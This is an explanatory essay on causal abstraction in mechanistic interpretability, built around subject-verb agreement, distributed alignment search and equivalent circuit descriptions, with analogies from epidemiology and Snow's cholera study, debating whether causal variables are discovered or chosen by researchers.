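# Whether the causal variables used to explain a language model's behaviour are discovered or chosen by the researcher

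## What is a causal variable in an explanation of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The whole computation is arithmetic, and anyone with a copy of the network can read any number in it, change that number, and rerun the steps that follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to turn this arithmetic into explanations people can follow. An example of such an explanation is that a quantity inside the network represents whether the subject of the sentence is plural, and that this quantity determines the form of the verb.

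A causal explanation of a language model's behaviour names a variable, such as "whether the subject is plural". Nothing in the network's code or weights has that name. Researchers propose the variable, look for numbers in the network that might represent it, and test the proposal by changing those numbers and watching the output. They disagree, depending on details of the test, about how much of the variable is then a fact about the network and how much comes from their own choices of concepts, sentences and methods.

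### Activations and layers

The network turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that in current models is often several thousand entries long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes for a particular text are its activations, while its weights stay the same for every text once training has ended. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer reads the vector at each token and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. In *CausalGym*, a benchmark for interpretability methods on grammatical tasks, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) infer from this design that if some property of the input affects the output, information about it must be present in the residual stream at one or more tokens in every layer. A researcher can therefore expect to find the information there, but this inference does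 not establish what form it takes.

Researchers often use grammatical number as a test case. In English, a present-tense verb must agree with the head noun of its subject, even when other nouns come between them. *Under the Hood* (2018) calls intervening nouns of the opposite number "attractors", like "senators" in "The author near the senators is". *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler pair, which will be the example throughout: "The key next to the counter" takes "is", and "The keys next to the counter" takes "are".

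### A causal model of the verb

In a sense, researchers already have a full causal explanation of how a network produces "is". As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, the weights and activation functions account for everything the network does, but in too much detail to help a person understand it. Researchers want a simpler causal explanation that is still true of the network.

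A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. The model proposed for the verb, called the high-level model, has a variable for the sentence, a variable SUBJECT NUMBER with the values "singular" and "plural", and a variable VERB with the values "is" and "are". One function takes the sentence and sets SUBJECT NUMBER according to the head noun. Another sets VERB to "is" if SUBJECT NUMBER is singular and "are" if it is plural.

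The high-level model is causal because it also covers interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding what normally determines it, and letting the rest of the computation run. If we set SUBJECT NUMBER to "plural" while the sentence still reads "The key next to the counter", the high-level model gives "are". The intervention is informative because it separates the variable from its usual cause, creating a combination that no ordinary English sentence produces. A variable in this sense has an input side (which sentences give it which value) and an output side (what changes when it changes), and Sutter and colleagues require both in their definition of a feature.

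The low-level model is the network itself, treated in the same way. Each activation is a variable, its possible values are real numbers, and its function is the arithmetic that computes it from earlier activations. A researcher can intervene on an activation by overwriting its value and letting the later layers run, whereas people who study brains or economies can rarely intervene on the parts of their systems at will.

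### Swapping activations between sentences

A number picked at random to overwrite an activation might never occur when the network processes real text, so the interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, takes the new value from another sentence. The researcher picks a base sentence, "The key next to the counter", and a source sentence, "The keys next to the counter", then runs the network on the source and saves the activations at some site. Next, the researcher runs the network on the base, replaces the activations at that site with the saved ones, and lets the computation continue. If the activations at that site carry SUBJECT NUMBER and nothing else that matters to the verb, the network should now favour "are". With the source "The lamp next to the counter", whose subject is also singular, the network should still favour "is".

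Swapping too much proves too little. To replace the whole vector at the word "key" in an early layer comes close to retyping the word, and any network that handles both sentences correctly would pass. So researchers try to swap only a part of the vector, and the simplest part is a single direction. Take a vector **a** of length one. The reading of the activations along **a** is the dot product: multiply matching entries and add. The intervention in *CausalGym* moves the base along **a** until its reading equals the source's:

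new activations = base + (source · **a** − base · **a**) **a**

As an invented example with only two activations, let **a** be (0.6, 0.8), the base (2, 1) and the source (5, −5). The base's reading along **a** is 2 and the source's is −1, so the base moves by −3 along **a** and becomes (0.2, −1.4). It now has the source's reading along **a**, but its reading at right angles to **a** is still −1 (the source's is −7). Any other information the vector holds about keys and counters is unchanged, as long as it lies at right angles to **a**.

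An older method was to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts grammatical number from the activations. A probe can succeed by using information that the network never uses, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says that later studies turned to interventions for this reason. In one study it describes, researchers nudged the activations of an earlier kind of language model towards the number that a probe should have predicted, and the model's agreement improved. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) applies interchange interventions to agreement in GPT-2 models, layer by layer and token by token. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature in the small model Pythia-70m that marks animate plural nouns and is partly responsible for the plural verbs that follow. The feature was obtained with a sparse autoencoder,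 a network that splits activations into many candidate features. These results give good reason to think that something in these networks corresponds to grammatical number.

### Alignment maps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to check by hand to show why a causal variable can correspond to a direction rather than a set of individual activations. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden activations hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the sum of these activations exceeds 1.8. The obvious high-level model has one variable for each input.

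Suppose the researcher matches each variable to one hidden activation. The base (0, 1) gives activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Swapping in the source's first activation should make the first variable, and therefore the output, "true". But 0.60 and 0.94 add up to 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the output stays "false". The explanation fails, even though the network solves the task perfectly, because the researcher looked at the activations in the wrong coordinates. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees before the swap, each coordinate equals one of the inputs, the swap yields (1, 1), and the output is "true", as predicted.

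An alignment map is an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, some of which can stand for high-level variables. Because the function is invertible, no information is lost, and the researcher can change the coordinates and then turn them back into ordinary activations. In the verb example, one coordinate might stand for SUBJECT NUMBER, while the others form a remainder outside the explanation.

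Researchers commonly restrict the map to rotations, which they justify with the linear representation hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts as linear subspaces of its activations, and for a concept with two values the subspace can be a single direction. Arora and colleagues see growing support for the hypothesis and so treat one direction as enough for grammatical number. Sutter and colleagues list a growing number of studies in which networks encode information nonlinearly, and they treat the permitted class of maps as an assumption about how networks store concepts. This seems right, since the swap tests a variable under a given class of maps without testing the class itself. Researchers can't avoid the assumption by permitting every map, because then some map will match any network to any algorithm.

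### When the two models agree

With a map in hand one can state what it takes for the high-level model to be true of the network. Start with the base sentence and the swap, and go by two routes. On one route, intervene in the network, let it run, and translate the result into high-level terms: if "are" is now more probable than "is", VERB has the value "are". On the other, translate the swap first. The new reading came from a sentence with a plural subject, so the swap translates as "set SUBJECT NUMBER to plural". Carry that out in the high-level model and read off VERB. If the two routes end in the same place for every input and every intervention that has a translation, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. In symbols,

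τ(L under i) = H under ω(i)

where L is the network, H the high-level model, i an intervention on the network, τ the translation of activations into high-level values, and ω the translation of interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, stress that models related in this way, up to translation, share their hypothetical statements as well as their factual ones. That is a much stronger demand than giving the same verbs for the same sentences.

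According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the translation ignores most of the network's variables, merges the rest into one variable for each high-level variable, and then merges the values of each resulting variable. For SUBJECT NUMBER, the last step turns a continuous reading into one of two words.

In the standard construction, a reading of, say, −1 counts as "plural" because the network produced it on a sentence to which the high-level model assigns "plural". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe this as stipulation, and add that the abstraction holds only if the stipulated values do not conflict with how the network behaves under intervention.

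### Counting the matches

Trained networks seldom satisfy the condition perfectly, and researchers cannot test every pair of sentences. They therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. For example, if researchers test 100 pairs of base and source sentences, and the network gives the predicted verb ("is" or "are") after 90 of the interventions, the IIA is 0.90.

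The meaning of that figure depends on how many of the pairs have subjects that differ in number. Suppose the subjects differ in 50 pairs and match in the other 50. An intervention that did nothing would still give the predicted result on the second 50, as long as the network gets the unaltered sentences right. If all ten misses fall among the pairs that differ, the swap flipped the verb in only 40 cases out of 50. Had the subjects differed in all 100 pairs, the same 0.90 would mean 90 flips out of 100. The formal definition therefore makes IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for all variables means that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. A score of 1 on 100 sampled pairs is evidence for this but does not prove it.

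IIA also does not measure how strongly the network favours a verb. *CausalGym* instead uses a log odds-ratio, which does. It multiplies the odds of "is" over "are" before the swap by the odds of "are" over "is" after it, then takes the natural logarithm. If the odds are 80 to 20 for "is" before the swap and 80 to 20 for "are" after it, the score is the logarithm of 4 × 4, about 2.8. A swap with no effect scores 0.

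### Distributed alignment search

The right rotation is obvious from the weights in the small network above, but not in a language model. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation from examples. For the verb, it would work as follows.

1. Write down the high-level model and freeze it together with the network. From here on neither of them changes.
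2. Choose a site, for instance the residual stream at the last token of the subject in one particular layer, and choose how many dimensions SUBJECT NUMBER may occupy there.
3. Assemble pairs of base and source sentences, and label each with the verb that the high-level model gives after the swap. For the base with "key" and the source with "keys" the label is "are", although the correct continuation of the base is "is".
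4. Begin with a random rotation. Rotate the activations of both sentences, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish. Compare its output with the label, adjust the rotation slightly so as to reduce the error (this is gradient descent), and repeat over many pairs.
5. Fix the rotation and compute the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

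The last step guards against a rotation that fits only the training pairs. Arora and colleagues train on 400 examples for each task and test on 100 others. Averaged over their 29 tasks, the directions that DAS learned in the model pythia-1b had a log odds-ratio of 10.74, compared with 0.03 for random directions. The tables in the original DAS paper, however, report IIA on the training data for the best of three runs, so they show how high an IIA the search can reach.

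They do show how much the results depend on step 2. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched, and the high-level model has one variable for "the first pair matches" and one for "the second pair matches". In a network with 16 activations per layer, the IIA in the first layer was 0.88 with an intervention size of one dimension, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. In the third layer it was 0.50 at every size, no better than chance. The network and the high-level model were the same throughout. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version of the method that also learns the number of dimensions, so the researcher has one fewer setting to choose.

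Several others remain. The table lists them for the verb, each with a different setting that a researcher might reasonably have used.

| What the researcher supplies | Setting in the example | Another possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | Number of the subject | Whether the subject noun ends in "s" |
| Its values | Singular, plural | One, two, more than two |
| The sentences | One template with "next to" | Sentences from newspapers |
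| The site | Last token of the subject | Last token before the verb |
| The size of the subspace | One dimension | Eight dimensions |
| The class of maps | Rotations | All invertible linear maps |
| The score | Share of predicted verbs | Log odds-ratio |

What the researcher does not supply is the rotation that comes out of the search and the accuracy that it achieves.

### What "chosen" and "discovered" can mean

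SUBJECT NUMBER is a chosen variable in that somebody decided to test it, but that decision did not determine the result. In the DAS experiments, for example, the researchers also proposed a high-level model of the matching task whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. This model solves the task perfectly on paper, but its IIA never rose above 0.55 in any layer or at any subspace size. If a result counts as "discovered" when the test could have gone against the researcher and did not, then a researcher can choose a causal variable and still discover its success.

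The direction that DAS returns is partly discovered and partly chosen. A search finds it, but the researcher first chooses the variable to look for, the site to search and the class of maps to allow. With other settings, the search might have returned a different direction.

People who call a variable discovered often mean more than either of these. They mean that the network determines which variables a correct explanation must contain, so researchers who started with different concepts would arrive at the same variables, or at least at ones that translate into each other. An IIA of 0.90 for SUBJECT NUMBER is not enough to establish this, because other variables can fit the same results. On pairs such as "key" and "keys", a variable for whether the noun ends in "s" changes exactly when SUBJECT NUMBER does, so the same 90 matches support it too.

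## Why would the variables be chosen by the researcher?

Somebody has to decide to test SUBJECT NUMBER. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, generalises from such decisions to argue that every causal variable is a subjective choice and that no formal method can remove the subjectivity. The author still wants researchers to pursue causal explanations, and proposes that they publish how they label their variables so that others can repeat and contest the labelling.

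### The argument step by step

1. Causal inference (the methods by which researchers work out what causes what) starts from variables that somebody has already defined.
2. These methods cannot supply the definitions, and they cannot validate them either.
3. Each set of variables opens one space of hypotheses and closes others.
4. Human judgement about what the variables mean therefore has to come before the formal work, and no formal result can replace it.

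Hardly anyone would dispute the starting point, since nobody can draw an arrow from SUBJECT NUMBER to VERB without having both.

The author next considers the claim that a certain attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, causes a model to be truthful. The mathematics of intervention does not determine which answers are truthful or exactly what to do to the head. The author writes that, in practice, researchers look at examples and check whether the values match their own expectations. The author sees the same difficulty in studies of the reasoning that models write out before answering, where researchers disagree about whether the right unit is a token, a sentence or a whole step. The author contributed to work that criticised activation patching as too coarse and offered a finer intervention, but now thinks greater precision does not help, because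 a finer intervention can be just as unclear in its meaning.

For the third step, suppose SUBJECT NUMBER has only the values "singular" and "plural". A researcher can then ask whether it determines the verb, but not whether the network treats two keys differently from ten. The author concludes that researchers can say nothing about a hypothesis space they did not choose, and that a study can at best falsify a small part of the one they did. This is slightly too strong, because some variables are functions of others. A researcher who finds that the network gives "are" both for "two" and for "more than two" has also learned something about "plural". But a finding about "plural" does not show whether the network treats "two" and "more than two" differently. Nor does this kind of inference help with a variable that nobody thought of.

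The last step is the most controversial. To support it, the author draws on two older arguments about causation, one from epidemiology and one from statistics.

### Which intervention on obesity?

Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, discusses a condition called consistency, which connects what happened to people with what would happen to them under an intervention. Let X be an exposure, such as body weight, and Y an outcome, such as death within ten years. Consistency requires that

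Y = Y(x) for everyone whose X is in fact x

where Y(x) is the outcome a person would have if somebody set X to x. The requirement looks trivial until x comes in several versions. Water does not kill a person who drinks a glass of it, and it does kill a person held under it for long enough, so "exposure to water" has no single Y(x).

Obesity raises the same problem less obviously. Before asking whether it causes death, a researcher has to say how the weight would change and over what period. Hernán counts the effect of obesity on mortality among the questions that people take for granted but that are not good scientific questions. Two people may reach the same body mass index, one through exercise and the other through liposuction, and their risks of death may differ. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, which defends Hernán's side, points out that even "no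 obesity" is ambiguous, since people can lose weight at the waist or at the hips, and current evidence suggests that the effects on the heart would differ.

Other epidemiologists think this asks too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that states such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying a particular gene would no longer count as causes, and that epidemiologists could study only interventions. *The formal approach* treats that conclusion as a misconception. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the demand itself. For him, an intervention is a convenient way of investigating nature, and a variable is a cause because other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone can say how to change it. The two sides disagree about interventions, but Pearl too needs the variable "obesity" before he can ask what responds to it, so the post's starting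 point holds whoever is right.

VanderWeele (2018) gives a definition that can be applied to a network. An intervention that sets X to x is well defined, for a given outcome and population, if X = x, together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature, entails one value of the outcome (or one distribution of values) for each individual. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong also ties well-definedness to the effect of interest.

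Overwriting an activation with the number 0.6 always passes VanderWeele's test, because the arithmetic that follows has exactly one result. Setting SUBJECT NUMBER to plural might fail it, because many different activations may count as plural, and the intervention is well defined for the verb only if all of them lead to the same verb. Hernán's worry therefore applies to the high-level variable and not to the activations themselves.

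### Two kinds of cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes hypothetical researchers who study total cholesterol without knowing that it has two components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Each component is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. The table gives the resulting shares of the population and the risk of heart disease in two versions of the example.

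| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk, version A | Risk, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% | 80% |

In version A, weighting each risk by its share gives an overall risk of 48.4%. Suppose a doctor could set everyone's total cholesterol to medium with either of two treatments. One makes HDL high and LDL low, which lowers the risk to 10%. The other makes LDL high and HDL low, which raises the risk to 80%.

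Observing people does not help either. Among those whose total is already medium, 12 in every 44 have the protective mix and 32 have the harmful one, so their average risk is about 61%, a figure that neither treatment would produce. A randomised trial would be worse in one respect, because it would give a single number for whichever drug the researchers happened to use, and nothing in the trial would show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines think an honest answer would give the whole range, put probabilities on the possible mixes, or be "can't tell".

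In version B, both ways of reaching a medium total lead to a 30% risk of heart disease. Setting the total to medium therefore has one definite effect on heart disease, even though total cholesterol is still a sum of two things the researchers know nothing about.

Data can separate the two versions, even if nobody has measured HDL or LDL or heard of them. Spirtes and Scheines add another illness, "Disease 1", which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of those with low HDL. One can calculate from their figures that, among people whose total is medium, version A gives heart disease to 36% of those with Disease 1 and 77% of those without it. In version B, the rate is 30% in both groups. If the total were all that mattered, Disease 1 would make no difference among people with the same total, so in version A something is wrong with treating the total as the cause.

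Spirtes and Scheines do not offer this as a general solution. The inference depends on assumptions linking statistical independence to causal structure, and they have to relax one of the usual assumptions for version B. In another example, their existing algorithm would need an additional check, and they say they have no general conditions for when such checks will work. They also note that a variable can be suitable for one effect but not another. In version B, setting the total to medium still leads to a 20% or a 90% rate of Disease 1, depending on the mix.

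*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* turns the idea into a rule that a variable is a good choice if its effect is the same however the low-level model implements it. For SUBJECT NUMBER, a researcher could take the value "plural" from sentences about keys, lamps and children, and swap each into "The key next to the counter". If the network favours "are" every time, the variable behaves like the total in version B, at least for these sources. If the network favours "are" with the value from "keys" but not with the value from "children", the variable behaves like the total in version A, and the researcher should look for a difference between the two kinds of source.

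### Snow's fieldwork

The post's idea of good practice comes from *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* (1991), by the statistician David Freedman. Freedman took a rather negative view of using regression to establish causes in the social sciences. Regression fits an equation that relates an outcome to several variables at once. His example of success was John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854, for which Snow went from door to door.

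Two companies supplied water to the same parts of south London. According to the historian Eyler, they competed for customers house by house, so their customers seemed to differ only in their water. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew its water from the Thames at Battersea, while the Lambeth company had recently moved its intake upriver, away from the sewage. Snow's variable was the company that supplied the house where a fatal cholera attack occurred.

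Snow found the value of his variable, the company that supplied a house, by asking the residents, and when they did not know, he took away a sample of the water in a small bottle. *On the communication of cholera by impure Thames water*, his report of October 1854, describes a chemical test for salt that gave 37.9 grains per gallon for Southwark and Vauxhall's water and 0.95 for Lambeth's. When he added silver nitrate, the two waters looked so different that he could tell them apart at once. In the sub-districts that Lambeth partly supplied, he counted 642 deaths up to 26 August. Southwark and Vauxhall had supplied the house in 509 of these cases, Lambeth had in 93, and the rest had other or unknown supplies.

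Snow's choice of variable affected which company a death was attributed to. A later official inquiry recorded the water supply of the house where each person died. Snow, who wanted the supply of the house where the person fell ill, objected that many people who fell ill in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall had died in workhouses supplied by Lambeth. The officials could not have used a formula to choose between these definitions, and someone had to know how the sick moved around London. But Snow had an objective reason for his preference, since water that a patient drank after falling ill cannot have caused the illness.

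Freedman would have agreed with much of the post. In *Statistical Models and Causal Inference* (2009), he lists "Which variables to enter in the regression?" among the choices that neither the data nor earlier science usually dictates, and concludes that judgement is critical. But in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather* he also calls for good design, relevant data and tests of predictions against reality in a variety of settings. Snow judged that the water company was worth studying, but a chemical test settled which company supplied the doubtful houses, and the deaths could have been spread evenly between the two companies' customers. It seems, then, that human judgement was not all that validated the variable.

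### The choices in one study

A study of a language model usually involves more decisions than Snow's did. Suppose a researcher wants to test the post's example, that a certain attention head causes a model to be truthful. The table lists decisions the researcher would face and how each could affect the result.

| Choice | Two reasonable options | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts | Trivia questions, or questions from a user who has a fact wrong | Whether the study measures recall of facts or willingness to contradict the user |
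| Concept | Answers that are true, or answers that match what the model represents as true | Whether an honest mistake counts as untruthful |
| Boundaries between values | "I'm not sure" counts as truthful, or gets a value of its own | Whether a head that makes the model evasive appears to make it truthful |
| Size of unit | Each sentence, or the whole answer | The value of an answer with one false sentence among five true ones |
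| Intervention | Set the head's output to zero, or swap in its output from another prompt | The size of the effect, and possibly its direction |
| Permitted maps | A single direction, or any invertible function | Whether a match is evidence of anything, since with every map permitted any network can match any algorithm |
| Passing score | 90% of predicted outputs, or more than a randomly chosen head achieves | Whether the same figures count as success |

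These choices also interact. Suppose a researcher counts "I'm not sure" as a truthful answer. Setting the attention head's output to zero might make the model hesitant and so raise its truthfulness score, while replacing that output with one from another prompt might leave the score unchanged. Two teams could therefore study the same head in the same model and disagree about whether it affects truthfulness, without either having made an error.

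### Three claims in one argument

The post treats all this as support for a single conclusion. It is better to separate three claims, because the evidence for them is very unequal:

- Researchers must specify their variables before they can test them.
- Several specifications fit the same evidence.
- Only human judgement can validate a specification.

Researchers must specify the variables first, almost by definition, and the table shows how much the specification includes. Even a researcher who lets an algorithm propose the variables has to define what it searches for.

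Whether several specifications fit the evidence depends on the case. The vast number of possible definitions, which the author stresses, does not show that more than one would pass. In the matching task, a variable for the identity of the first object was a plausible candidate, but it failed. "The noun ends in s" fits every result from "key" and "keys", but a single sentence with "children" would distinguish it from SUBJECT NUMBER, so this apparent tie comes from testing a narrow set of sentences. Some ties may survive every test that anyone could run, which would be a much more serious problem for people who want a unique explanation. Showing that such ties exist would take a separate proof or experiments, because it does not follow from the fact that a researcher had to choose the variables.

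The strongest of the three claims, that only human judgement can validate a variable, does not follow from the need to specify the variable first. In both versions of the cholesterol example, the researchers specify the same variable, with the same three values, before they look at any data. The variable fails as a cause of heart disease in version A and succeeds in version B. The researchers' judgement is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the different results.

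The author can reply that a test of this kind shows that a variable has a stable effect, but not that the variable deserves its name. Someone still has to judge that "children" is plural, and that a direction in the activations which reliably changes the verb is SUBJECT NUMBER rather than something that merely accompanies it in English. This seems right, but it is a narrower claim than the one in the post. Once people have defined "plural", whether the property they defined controls the verb depends on the network.

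A person also has to accept the test itself, such as the rule that every way of setting a variable should have the same effect, but this is true of any measurement. Snow had to accept that salt was a reliable sign of which company supplied the water, yet few people would conclude that the amount of salt in the water was subjective.

How much the remaining judgement matters depends on the concept. English speakers rarely disagree about whether "keys" is plural, so replacing one judge with another would hardly change a study of SUBJECT NUMBER, but they may well disagree about whether an evasive answer is truthful. The post's argument is strongest for variables like "truthful" and "helpful", which are also among those people most want explanations to include.

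### Could unsupervised learning make the choice?

A reader of the post asked whether unsupervised learning and nonparametric statistics are attempts at a fully objective framework. Unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and nonparametric statistics avoids assuming that the data fit a fixed form of equation. If such methods could find the variables, the researcher would seem not to need to choose them.

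Another commenter answered that the choice has only moved to the data and the algorithm. A scientist who trains on whatever data are available has in effect decided that they are good enough, even without thinking about it. The post's author replied similarly that both kinds of method need a way of representing the input, and that both constrain the variables they may find, for example through statistical independence or a particular measure of distance. The author argued that people judge whether these constraints are reasonable by looking at what the method produces on examples where they already know "what looks right".

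*Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that ill-defined variables can cause errors in standard methods of causal search, and proposes detecting such variables by breaking the data down into statistically independent components. The post's argument applies to this method too, because independence is itself an assumption that somebody chose. This makes a convincing case that no method is free of choices.

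The case that familiar examples are the only check is weaker. An assumption of independence makes predictions about data nobody has looked at yet, and a researcher can test them. With a network, a researcher can also change a proposed variable and see whether the output changes as predicted, regardless of how the variable looks to a human reader.

In the same reply, the author adds that unsupervised methods usually learn from observation alone, and cites work by Bareinboim and colleagues for the claim that observation almost never determines what interventions would do. This limit is severe in epidemiology, where Snow could not repeat the summer of 1854 with a household switched to Lambeth's water. A researcher who can intervene directly on a language model does not face this limit, but still has to specify which changes to the activations count as setting SUBJECT NUMBER to "plural".

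## Can one system be correctly described with different causal variables?

Researchers can distinguish the variable "the noun ends in s" from SUBJECT NUMBER by testing a sentence with "children", which is plural but doesn't end in s. But no experiment can decide between two descriptions of a system if each is an exact translation of the other. Two researchers using such descriptions can still disagree about whether one of the variables affects the outcome. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand.

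### Two circuits for one task

The task is a simplified version of the matching task from the DAS experiments. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The output C should be 1 if A1 equals A2 and A3 equals A4, or if both equalities fail, and 0 otherwise. Let same(x, y) be 1 when x and y are equal and 0 when they differ.

The B circuit compares each pair and then compares the two results:

B1 = same(A1, A2), B2 = same(A3, A4), C = same(B1, B2)

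The D circuit also compares the first pair, but it works out the answer to the whole task in one step and copies it to the output:

D1 = same(A1, A2), D2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4)), C = D2

The wiring matters here. D2 reads the four inputs and takes nothing from D1, so no wire leads out of D1.

The D circuit's variables translate to the B circuit's as B1 = D1 and B2 = same(D1, D2). The reverse translation is D1 = B1 and D2 = same(B1, B2). For example, on the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the D circuit has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0. These translate to B1 = 1 and B2 = same(1, 0) = 0, which are the values the B circuit computes. The values in both circuits depend only on whether each pair of inputs matches, so four rows cover all 16 possible inputs.

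| Example input | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every combination of B1 and B2 goes with exactly one combination of D1 and D2, so the translation loses nothing in either direction.

### Flipping B1 and flipping D1

In the top row, C is 1. If we force B1 to 0 in the B circuit, B2 stays at 1, so the two differ and C becomes 0. If we force D1 to 0 in the D circuit, D2 still gets its value from the inputs and stays at 1, so C stays at 1.

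B1 and D1 both record whether the first pair matches, and they have the same value on every row. Yet a researcher who uses the B circuit will report that whether the first pair matches affects the answer, while one who uses the D circuit will report that it does not.

The researchers disagree because they hold different variables fixed. Flipping B1 alone leaves B2 at 1 and leads from the top row to the row for 1, 0, 0, 0, where D1 and D2 have both changed. Flipping D1 alone leaves D2 at 1 and leads from the top row to the bottom row, where B1 and B2 have both changed. Flipping B2 alone is the same as flipping D2 alone. Once the researchers translate between the two descriptions, they agree about what would happen in every case.

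The translation of an intervention can be awkward. To force B1 to 1 on every input, a researcher working with the D circuit has to hold D1 at 1 and also replace the function for D2 with same(A3, A4). To force B1 to 0, the researcher holds D1 at 0 and makes D2 equal to 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. (The paper prints the first recipe as the one for 0, a slip that does not affect the argument.)

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that such a recipe exists for every invertible translation. If F stands for the functions of the original model and τ for the translation, the functions of the translated model are

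F\*(v) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v)))

To get the new functions, we translate the values back, apply the old functions, and translate the result forward. For the D circuit, this gives B2 = same(same(A1, A2), same(same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4))). Comparing a value with same(A1, A2) twice returns the original value, so the expression reduces to same(A3, A4), which is the B circuit's function for B2.

### A network that contains the comparisons

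On paper the two circuits are on an equal footing. A particular network might still favour one of them, and Geiger and colleagues write the weights of a small network by hand for which the B circuit needs no translation at all. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0, an operation known as ReLU. The units of the first layer are

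H1 = max(0, A1 − A2), H2 = max(0, A2 − A1), H3 = max(0, A3 − A4), H4 = max(0, A4 − A3)

Let p be H1 + H2, which is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, and let q be H3 + H4, which does the same for the second pair. The second layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output is

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

If both pairs match, Y is 0. If both differ, the total is −1.98, and Y is also 0. If only one pair differs, Y is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. So C is 1 when Y is 0, and 0 when Y is above 0. (The printed weights lack the two minus signs. Without them, the network gets some inputs wrong. In the longer version of the example in *Causal Abstraction*, the printed weights also lack them, but the formula for the output includes them.)

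We get the B circuit by combining H1 and H2 into B1, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise, combining H3 and H4 into B2 in the same way, and ignoring the second layer. An interchange intervention supports this mapping. On the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first layer is 0, 0, 0, 1 and Y is 0.01. We then replace H1 and H2 with their values from a source input that begins with 1, 0, which are 1 and 0. After the replacement, p and q are both 1, Y falls to 0, and C becomes 1. The B circuit also predicts that C becomes 1, because B1 and B2 are then both 0.

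This does not hold for the D circuit. D1 is not supposed to affect anything, but overwriting its natural candidate, the pair H1 and H2, changed the output above. The second-layer unit that carries p also fails as a candidate, because changing it from 0 to 1 on the same base lowers Y to 0.

Does this make the B circuit the privileged description of the network? It does have an advantage if the units are the starting point, and the units are not an arbitrary place to start, since ReLU acts on each of them separately. But grouping does not single out the B circuit. Suppose a researcher keeps H1 and H2 as D1, ignores H3 and H4, and treats the whole second layer as D2. The result is a chain:

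D1 = same(A1, A2), D2 = same(D1, same(A3, A4)), C = D2

The chain describes this network as accurately as the B circuit does and needs no translation either. In the chain, unlike in the D circuit, D2 depends on D1, so flipping D1 changes the output. Both the chain and the B circuit have a variable for whether the first pair matches, but only the B circuit has one for whether the second pair matches.

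Requiring a correct description to come from grouping units alone also creates a more practical difficulty. When researchers trained a network on the matching task instead of setting its weights by hand, they could not find the B circuit by grouping units and had to rotate the activations first. A rotation is itself an invertible translation. Under the grouping requirement, the B circuit would be wrong about the trained network, even though it predicts what interventions on the rotated activations do.

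Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that a system built like the D circuit implements the B circuit, in a minimal sense of "implements". They think the intuition that it doesn't really implement B comes from ideas about what makes an explanation good, which they connect with predicting behaviour on new inputs.

### Particles and grue

Translations of this kind are not peculiar to computation. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2, neither of which affects the other. One can describe them equally well with the mixed variables

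Q = 2P1 + P2, R = P1 + 2P2

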